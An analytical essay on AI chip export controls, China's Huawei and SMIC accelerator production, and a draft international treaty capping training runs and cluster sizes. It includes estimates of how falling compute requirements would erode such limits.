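The spread of the MOSFET offers no precedent for a chip that helps its maker find it after the sale. An ordinary MOS chip of the 1970s had no remotely readable serial number and no connection to its manufacturer, and it worked until it broke. Tracking it would also have made no economic sense. A $1 million timing system covering 100,000 accelerators would cost $10 per accelerator, which is trivial for a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars but almost four times the average price of a MOS chip in 1975.

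The nearest precedent is the Cray supercomputer, whose owners depended on its maker's engineers. Accelerators sell by the million, as standard microprocessors did, but their owners rely on the maker for drivers, security fixes and the software that programs run on. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that a designer could add location checks by updating a chip's firmware, the basic software that operates it.

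This reliance has limits because an accelerator keeps working even if its owner never installs another update, and smugglers have good reason not to install one. The signed reports in Fleet Intelligence work only on Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Epoch AI estimates that about 83 per cent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, which are older. Blackwell chips made up roughly half of those smuggled in 2025, so the newer features would have covered more of the trade each year if someone had required them before the sale.

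Honest owners also have objections to tracking. A bank or an army may keep its computers off the internet on purpose, and a chip that answers a server in another country needs a connection that an intruder might also use. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Supporters of the bill reply in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill forbids these mechanisms, but the passage they quote says only that nothing in the bill requires a kill switch or a lock that stops the chip outside a permitted area. Aguirre's proposal for chips that switch themselves off in the wrong place goes well beyond anything Congress is considering.

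John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, told Marketplace in *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that compulsory tracking could backfire if the aim is to preserve America's lead in AI. How much it would backfire depends on what else customers can buy. A cloud company in Malaysia that dislikes Fleet Intelligence will probably install it anyway as long as no one outside the American supply chain can offer comparable chips in the same quantity.

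## China's effort to make its own accelerators

China is trying to build an entire accelerator supply chain of its own, from chip design to the machines that print the chips. If it succeeds, the United States and its allies will no longer be able to cut off the world's supply of accelerators. The MOS transistor had a second maker within a year of Bell's first working device, and dozens of firms sold MOS chips by the 1970s. China's accelerators are taking longer. They already supply about half of the Chinese market, but their combined computing power is only a few per cent of what Nvidia sells worldwide.

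### Who sells accelerators in China

Press reports often put Chinese makers at 41 per cent of China's accelerator market in 2025 and Nvidia at 55 per cent. Both figures come from a report by the market-research firm IDC that Reuters saw, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). IDC counted about 4 million accelerator cards, including 2.2 million from Nvidia and 1.65 million from Chinese companies. Huawei shipped 812,000, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head about 265,000, and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin about 116,000 each.

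The same reports often say that Nvidia's share had been about 95 per cent in 2022. Tom's Hardware notes that this figure is Nvidia's own claim about its position before the American controls, and reports that the investment firm Bernstein put the share at 66 per cent in 2024. Nvidia's share has clearly fallen, but these figures are a poor measure of how far, because one comes from Nvidia and the other from an outside firm.

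The fall continued in the first half of 2026, when Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, and its share dropped to 34 per cent. Huawei shipped 572,000, for 28 per cent, according to the IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Including the next four Chinese companies, domestic makers had at least 47 per cent. Eric Xu of Huawei said that Ascend, Huawei's line of accelerators, now outsells Nvidia in China (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, 2026). IDC's figures don't support this for the first half of the year, though it could be true of later months.

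IDC's market shares count a weak card the same as a strong one. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), reports that IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted. The shares therefore show which companies are winning orders but are a poor measure of how much computing power China is getting.

### Half an H100 per chip

Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, does about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, roughly half as many as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. On 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's current B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950, according to an Epoch AI study of Huawei. Epoch AI had earlier found that the gap between the two companies' best chips narrowed from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold when Huawei's best chip was the 910C, but it now expects the gap to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. The gap is smaller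 in memory speed, where the best version of the 950 is half as fast as the B300.

On paper the 950 is slower than the 910C, which Epoch AI's totals imply is worth about 0.8 of an H100. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, a study for the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that Chinese factories may be struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. Epoch AI's explanation is yield. The 910C has two pieces of processor silicon, or dies, of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC reportedly made many of them. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's largest foundry, and its two dies are only about 400 square millimetres each. If 70 per cent of SMIC's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, as Epoch AI assumes, the yield formula gives

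400 mm²: Y = 0.7^(400/137) ≈ 35 per cent

665 mm²: Y = 0.7^(665/137) ≈ 18 per cent

With the smaller dies, about twice as much of each wafer ends up in working chips.

Ascend chips also tend to fall short of their specifications in use. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that the 910C performed about 60 per cent as well as an H100. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Huawei's programming tools, called CANN, are much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Although domestic makers have more than half of the market, Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

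Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them, as the builders of computer clusters did in the 1990s. Its new SuperPoD connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950s, which together match the peak speed of about 4,100 H100s. Distant chips in a SuperPoD have to share connections, so the system works best when software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best in large systems, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to tell how well they work.

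### How many chips Huawei makes

Nobody outside Huawei knows its exact output, so the table gives estimates, in thousands of chips. McGuire collected the first three, and Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* published Bloomberg's.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 (all Chinese makers) | 200 | – | – |
| SemiAnalysis, a research firm | 200–300 | – | – |
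| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300–400 | – | – |
| Bloomberg (910C only) | about 300 | 600 | – |
| McGuire, middle scenario | 400 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| McGuire, high scenario | 800 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| IDC (shipments in China) | 812 | 572 (first half) | – |
| Epoch AI | 800 | 1,500 | – |

Most 2025 forecasts were too low by a factor of two or more. McGuire had called 800,000 a very aggressive assumption, but it turned out to be about right. Part of the difference may come from older Ascend models that Bloomberg's figure leaves out.

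Much of this output depended on foreign parts. TSMC made nearly 3 million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of American rules, after Huawei ordered them through an intermediary. Chinese companies also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024. A teardown of the 910C found a TSMC processor and South Korean memory. The 2025 figures therefore reflect Huawei's skill in design and procurement more than they reflect Chinese manufacturing.

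Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million Huawei chips for 2026 is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. That is about four times as many chips as Huawei, each with almost seven times the computing power. Huawei's total computing power would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch AI's range. McGuire's high scenario gave 4 per cent. Most forecasters underestimated how many chips Huawei would make, but they were right that its total computing power would be small.

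Huawei's output for 2026 is still a lot of hardware. It would fill almost nine data centres the size of Colossus 1 when it opened, and it exceeds the median estimate of what smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025 combined.

Ascend chips are also fairly cheap. Huawei expected $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. That works out at about $8,000 a chip, against roughly $40,000 for a B300. Chips at this price should spread to more owners, by the price test in the 1995 Stanford study of supercomputers. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt. But Huawei admitted in September that supply couldn't keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*), so it has few chips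 to export.

### Memory is the current limit

Epoch AI thinks HBM limits Huawei's output more than anything else. Of the 1.5 million chips for 2026, about 750,000 are a version of the 950 with slower, cheaper memory. Another 430,000 are 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and 80,000 are 950s with newly smuggled HBM. Only the remaining 240,000 have Chinese HBM. Chinese suppliers could in principle make the processor and memory for 990,000 of these chips, equivalent to about 500,000 H100s or 2 per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI expects the HBM stockpile to run out during 2026.

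Most Chinese HBM comes from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). It has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's H200, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In October CXMT was reportedly planning to start production even though only 20 to 30 per cent of its output worked (Hess 2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*).

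A low yield like this can improve quickly because a stack fails if any of its layers fails. If a stack has eight layers and each works 84 per cent of the time, the yield is 0.84⁸, or about 25 per cent. If each layer worked 95 per cent of the time, the yield would be 66 per cent. CXMT is also expanding, and SemiAnalysis expects it to go from starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028.

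If SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's capacity is roughly right, memory is a tighter limit for Huawei than SMIC's production lines. Liang and Li (2026) see SMIC as the tighter limit, arguing in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that its advanced lines are a more immediate constraint than design. But SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres, which at a 35 per cent yield is enough for about 25 Ascend 950s. The 1.07 million planned for 2026 would therefore need only about 3,600 wafers a month, and even at a 10 per cent yield they would need less than a quarter of SMIC's capacity. Smaller designers may have more trouble getting wafers, because they compete with Huawei and with phone chips for the same lines.

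Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead over what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone into two parts:

lead in computing power = lead in usable HBM × lead in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

As Chinese memory output grows, the weakness of Huawei's processors will matter more. In September Huawei moved up the release of the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters to early 2027. This will provide a better processor sooner but won't increase the supply of memory.

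### Printing chips without EUV

SMIC's processors are weaker than TSMC's largely because SMIC has no EUV machines. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell one to China. SMIC uses older machines that print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, whose wavelength is too long to print the finest lines in one pass. SMIC therefore has to split the pattern for a layer into several coarser patterns and print them in turn. Each extra pass takes time and must line up almost perfectly with the last, which raises costs and lowers yields. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI expects that twofold gap to last until at least 2030.

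Controls on chip-making equipment began under the first Trump administration, and the Biden administration expanded them. The Netherlands and Japan have adopted their own limits. The rules have gaps because each country regulates its own companies. For example, American controls cover Lam Research's machines for etching the deep holes that connect stacked chips, but China can still buy similar machines from Tokyo Electron.

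China is weakest in lithography machines, a good example of what the 1987 National Academies panel called keystone equipment. In 2026 it began producing its own immersion DUV machines, the most advanced kind of DUV (Li, 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). The target is about five a year, while ASML makes 130 (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). Huawei is funding lithography suppliers and pressing SMIC to use their machines. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the flagship model uses lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML.

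A Chinese EUV machine is further off. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October that China was developing one (WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). A prototype exists but had made no chips by August. The Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex has shown an EUV light source that it says has 90 per cent domestic parts. The source produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). Chip makers began volume production with ASML's machines when the sources reached about 250 watts, so each exposure would take about 17 times as long with a 15-watt source. Someone also has to build the mirrors and the rest of the machine, so Epoch AI's guess that Chinese EUV will arrive after 2030 seems reasonable.

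Huawei plans to get around the problem by stacking two layers of processor silicon, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Export controls don't cover most of the bonding tools it needs. Huawei is starting with phone chips, where its first partial version raised density by 54 per cent, and plans to extend the technique to Ascend in 2030. Large chips are much harder to stack because both layers have to work, and a larger layer is more likely to have a defect. On Epoch AI's assumptions about defects, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, but only 1 or 2 per cent of two-layer chips of 800 square millimetres would. Nvidia is expected to ship stacked processors in 2028, on a much denser process.

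Epoch AI estimates that Huawei is three to four years behind Nvidia in chip performance. Russian processors in 1992, by comparison, were at least seven years behind Intel's. China also has a home market that took about 2 million accelerators in six months, legal access to many foreign tools and a large workforce of chip engineers, none of which the Soviet Union could match. However, CXMT's low yields resemble the trouble Soviet and East German factories had moving from a good sample to cheap mass production.

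### Did the controls create the industry?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that American controls have forced Nvidia to cede a $50 billion Chinese market to Huawei. The controls have also benefited SMIC. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, describes the sanctions as giving it captive customers, and its factories ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Huang's argument is strongest on software, because Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's Ascend chips find faults that Huawei then fixes, which makes its CANN software a better substitute for Nvidia's CUDA.

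Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted its own chips anyway. The Chinese government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, and Huawei released CANN in 2018, four years before the first accelerator rules. Beijing has also steered buyers towards domestic chips, and in 2025 many local governments building computing centres had implicit instructions to buy them. McGuire thought China's refusal of Nvidia's H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to win access to better chips. But Beijing has since held up the better H200s too, which suggests that China is willing to give up some computing power to protect its own makers. If so, relaxing the controls might not win back Nvidia's customers. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, likewise cites industry observers who call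 the shift to domestic chips irreversible whatever Washington does.

The controls probably had two opposite effects on Huawei. Limits on finished accelerators left Chinese buyers short of chips, and their orders now pay for Huawei's research. Limits on lithography machines and HBM reduced the number of chips Huawei could make. We can't observe what would have happened without these limits, but the second effect looks larger so far because Huawei has more orders than it can fill. SMIC expects the AI chip supply chain to remain tight through 2027 (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*).

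Forecasts that stress China's progress are mostly about its home market. Bernstein expects Nvidia's share of that market to fall to about 8 per cent in the coming years, and other analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90 per cent of the market (Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*). *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) reports a forecast that China will be 66 per cent self-sufficient in advanced chips by 2035.

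Supporters of the controls talk about total computing power instead. McGuire predicts that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027. If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects it to make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. These forecasts are compatible with the ones about market share, since Huawei could dominate a Chinese market that remains badly short of chips.

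The best single test is how many H100-equivalents Huawei makes with Chinese memory in 2028. Epoch AI's model projects that Nvidia will make over 20 times as many, even at the end of its range most favorable to Huawei, so the model would be wrong if Huawei made more than about 5 million. CXMT's yields should give an earlier sign. The supporters' view would also be much weaker if a Chinese EUV machine made saleable chips before 2030, or if Chinese developers chose Ascend to train their best models when they could legally buy Nvidia's chips.

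Huawei could make a small fraction of what Nvidia makes and still produce a large amount of hardware. In a scenario that Epoch AI calls optimistic, China starts 18 times as many wafers for HBM at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Companies worldwide had bought about 20 million by the end of 2025.

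## A draft treaty on AI chips and the shrinking amount of hardware that matters

Now that China has an accelerator industry of its own, any lasting worldwide limit on AI hardware would need its cooperation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead together. They want to stop anyone building AI far more intelligent than humans until researchers know how to do it safely, which they think may take decades. They accept that neither government would sign it today, but the draft is still useful because it gives numbers for what control would require.

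### Limits on training runs and on clusters

The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, who would check that the code used only approved methods. Smaller runs would need no approval. For existing models, the treaty would limit further training to 10²³ FLOP. Many of these models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, are already public. Nobody can stop people using them, but Scher and colleagues think governments could still prevent large modifications.

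These limits are low. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would reach that total in about seven hours. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, and because better training methods keep increasing what a run of a given size can achieve.

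An outsider can't see how many operations a training run has used, so the treaty also limits hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Governments would have 120 days to find and list all such clusters. They would then update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their chips, though some small clusters might have to move into larger data centres. If inspectors couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

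Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips based on how long they would take to reach the training limits. Using 8-bit numbers at half of peak speed, 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Someone with an undeclared but legal cluster could therefore easily do a run that should have had approval, but a banned run would take them years.

The treaty would allow two standard servers of eight H100s each in one building, but not a third. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 starts at about 760 H100s, so the treaty's limit is roughly 47 times stricter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By coincidence, this is close to the price below which computers became hard to control, according to the 1995 Stanford study. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000,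 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

The memory limit covers some clusters that fall below the limit on computing power. Sixteen of the H20 chips that Nvidia designed for China have only as much computing power as 2.4 H100s, but they have more memory than 16 H100s, so they would have to be declared.

### New chips and old ones

Barnett, who also co-wrote the treaty, has examined how governments could lose the ability to enforce such an agreement. Tracking new chips is the easier part because they all come from a few factories. Under the treaty, monitors would follow each accelerator from the production of its processor and memory until someone installed it in a declared facility. Any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan could take part without signing, as it already does with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Sales of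 chip-making machines would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country might join the treaty, build factories and then leave.

Chips that have already been sold are harder to track, especially smuggled ones, which may not appear in any accurate sales record. Scher and colleagues argue that these chips will still matter after new production outnumbers them, as it soon will, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. This seems right. By the median estimate, smuggled chips made up only about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but that would be enough for six clusters of 100,000 H100s each.

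Each government would also have to convince its rivals that it had no hidden chips. Even an honest government might struggle to do this if it refused to let foreign inspectors into its military data centres.

Barnett classifies the ways of losing control by how easily governments could reverse them. Other states that refuse inspections may later accept them. Governments would find it difficult to collect hardware that has spread widely, and almost impossible to undo the discovery of a more efficient training method or the release of a dangerous model.

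There may be no warning before it is too late, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Barnett therefore recommends acting early. This is sensible for easy measures, such as keeping records of new chips, but less helpful for burdensome ones, because the same argument would have applied five years ago and may still apply five years from now.

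Officials in the 1990s had a better guide, because they could compare the fastest computer whose spread nobody could control with the slowest one that a military task needed. For AI, the treaty's figure of 16 H100s is a rough equivalent of the first number. The second is unknown, but a guess at it shows how quickly it could fall below the first.

### When 16 chips could do the work of 100,000

Suppose that a dangerous model takes 90 days to train on 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run takes

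100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Sixteen H100s running in the same way for 90 days do about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or 6,250 times less. If better methods divide the computation needed for the same model by g every year, the 16 chips can do the job after

t = ln 6,250 / ln g years

Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The gap closes in about eight years if g is 3, four years if it is 10 and two years if it is 60.

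The calculation assumes that g stays constant, that a small cluster benefits from new methods as much as a large one, and that the model fits in the small cluster's memory during training, which takes more memory than running the model. The 90-day limit is arbitrary. An owner willing to wait a year would get four times as much computation from the same chips, which would bring the date forward by about 15 months if g is 3.

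The treaty's limit on training runs would become inadequate before its limit on clusters. The example run is about 300 times the size of the largest run the treaty allows, and a threefold improvement each year would close that gap in a little over five years. Inspectors could then legally approve a run that would produce the dangerous model.

The treaty's limits would have to keep falling, whereas the supercomputer limits of the 1990s kept rising. Scher and colleagues calculate that if methods improve threefold a year, the size of cluster that needs monitoring shrinks to a third each year. Starting from 16 H100s, it would be about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and 0.6 after three. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card already has about a third of an H100's performance by the measure that American export rules use.

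Better hardware makes this worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the equivalent of 16 H100s would cost about $60,000 after eight years.

For these reasons the treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike this but see no alternative, since ordinary home computers would otherwise eventually become dangerous, and governments should not monitor them. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to such research, few enough that governments could keep in touch with them through interviews and whistleblower schemes.

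### How fast training methods improve

The treaty's threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who led that study, now thinks the rate is around tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. A separate Epoch AI analysis, based on the company's index of model capabilities, gives about sixfold.

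Ho calls the evidence shoddy. Companies seldom publish how much computation they used, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so there are few models to compare over long periods. Some estimates draw a line through a handful of models with similar scores, which has occasionally produced rates as absurd as 30,000-fold a year. A critic of Ho's own study argued that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than it estimated.

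The more important question for the treaty is whether small clusters get the full benefit. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the 2024 study's finding that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other research that the untested ones also accounted for less than tenfold. At small scale, they could therefore explain less than a hundredfold of the 22,000-fold gain.

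They next trained transformers, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. In Ho's summary, it needed 6.3 times less computation than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the much larger runs of 2023 and found that most of the efficiency gain they could account for came from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The apparently steady progress may have come largely from companies applying a few discoveries at ever larger scale.

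If so, 16 chips would take longer to catch up. Ho calculates that these results imply an improvement of about 2.2-fold a year for runs of 10²³ FLOP, which is roughly twice the compute 16 H100s can provide in 90 days. At that rate, the gap in the example would take about 11 years to close. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a later analysis by Gundlach, puts the improvement at about 1.6-fold a year when the amount of data and the size of the model stay fixed. At that rate, closing the gap would take 19 years.

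The treaty might also slow efficiency gains by limiting the size of training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that the apparent gains would have been much smaller if companies had not kept using more computation. Under a ban on large runs, methods that only help at large scale would no longer be useful, even if some forbidden research continued.

There are good reasons not to rely on this. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying their results to runs of 10²³ FLOP means extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. Ho also thinks much of the progress came from better training data, which the experiments did not test. He points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation.

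Small developers can also use distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early case that kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities for 3 per cent of the training computation. Someone with 16 chips therefore may not need to repeat a large run if they can distil an existing model. But someone has to train the large model first, so a ban on large runs would still make it harder to go beyond existing capabilities.

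For the example run, four to eleven years seems more reasonable than two to eight. Two years would require a rate above Ho's 80 per cent range, even though the cluster is too small to benefit from some of the gains.

### Many small clusters

Developers normally train a model in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange less data, so the groups can be far apart. If these methods become good enough, someone could train a large model on many clusters that are each small enough to escape monitoring.

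Sixteen H100s do about a twentieth of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. If splitting up the work lost no efficiency, about 20 such clusters, worth about $10 million in total at 2025 prices, could do a banned run in three months. In practice some efficiency is always lost, as owners of home-made computer clusters found in the 1990s. The treaty counts chips that work on the same job as one cluster even if they are in different places, so the arrangement would be illegal, but it would be hard to detect.

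Barnett reports that leading AI companies and smaller groups are still publishing research on distributed training, and suggests several responses. A memory limit like the treaty's makes it harder for each site to hold a large model. Governments could also lower the permitted cluster size, but that would mean inspecting many more people's computers. They could ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic patterns, though a capable adversary might be able to disguise them. They could also have intelligence agencies search for distributed training projects.

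### Why running a model takes so little hardware

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a token, it does about two operations for each of its parameters, as its weights are also called. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust every parameter. It repeats this for trillions of tokens. A model with a trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs

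6 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

which is the run in the example. Producing one token with the finished model takes only 2 × 10¹² FLOP. Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed could in principle produce about 3,000 tokens a second, though the speed of their memory would usually hold them well below that. The same 16 chips would need more than 1,500 years to train the model.

The chips also need enough memory to hold the model. At 8 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes, which is within the treaty's limit of 1,280. Barnett thinks it very likely that a dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster, and concludes that governments need to act before anyone trains one. Deleting the model afterwards would not be enough, because training leaves many copies on different chips and no government can prove to another that it has deleted them all.

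Some recent models are larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even at 4 bits per parameter, it would take up 1,500 gigabytes, too much for an undeclared cluster. But at about 3.4 bits it would just fit, not counting the memory it needs while running. The memory limit therefore makes it harder to run the largest models in secret but doesn't reliably prevent it.

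The amount of hardware needed to run a model of a given ability is also shrinking. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, which roughly supports Sam Altman's tenfold figure. Better algorithms account for about a threefold drop each year. The rest comes from better hardware and from competition between companies, which lowers the price without reducing the number of chips needed.

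### From the frontier to a home computer

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights and run it on their own hardware. The table shows how far such models trail the best closed ones. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and those for individual models come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

| What was measured | Date | Lag behind the frontier |
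|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, overall | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Best open-weight models, overall | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

The lag depends on the test, but it is less than a year in every row. It is much shorter than the crossing times in the 16-chip example because open-weight developers such as Moonshot can train on large clusters and then give the model away, so users can skip the expensive training. One company can spread a capability by publishing a model years before anyone could train an equivalent one on a small cluster.

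Home users have to wait longer, since few people own enough hardware to run a model with 3 trillion parameters. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may have been somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

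The treaty would let people keep running existing models because Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that those models were not dangerous enough to require stricter limits. That judgement needs repeating with each new release. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, another Chinese open-weight model, could build working attacks on the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that its makers had published but not yet sent to users. Nobody could withdraw the models that are already public, so a treaty signed now would start with more capable ones in circulation than a treaty signed in 2025.

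### Whether limiting the spread is worth it

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against relying on non-proliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands. They think it is very hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also call it brittle. If safety depends on a few organisations keeping their models secure, one leak or uncooperative developer can defeat the policy, and by then society may have neglected its other defences. They would rather make society resilient, for example by improving cybersecurity, so that it can cope when bad actors get capable AI.

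The record of open-weight models supports Narayanan and Kapoor on enforcement. Scher and colleagues disagree with them about resilience, because they expect some uses of advanced AI, possibly including biological weapons, to be much cheaper to carry out than to defend against. They also think that superintelligent AI would leave no chance to recover from a first failure. Anyone who shares that belief will accept a very intrusive policy even if it only works for a while. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become so powerful so suddenly, which accounts for much of the disagreement.

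Another reply is that large amounts of hardware remain valuable even when small amounts become capable. The owner of 100,000 chips can use a better training method just as the owner of 16 can, and Gundlach and colleagues found that progress has favoured developers with more computing power. David Feith made a similar case for export controls in testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026, arguing that access to vast computing power lets a developer train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems.

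Large stocks of chips also matter for serving customers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling the original Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it didn't have enough computing capacity. Sixteen chips may be enough to run a model for a small group, but a company with millions of users, or a government that wants a hundred thousand AI researchers working at once, needs far more.

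This reply is strong if the worry is which country or company leads in AI, but much weaker if the worry is that a small group could do something terrible with a model of fixed ability, because the group doesn't need to be ahead of anyone. Controlling hardware can only delay that danger, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. In cybersecurity, defenders currently have about six or seven months to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers can download something equally good.
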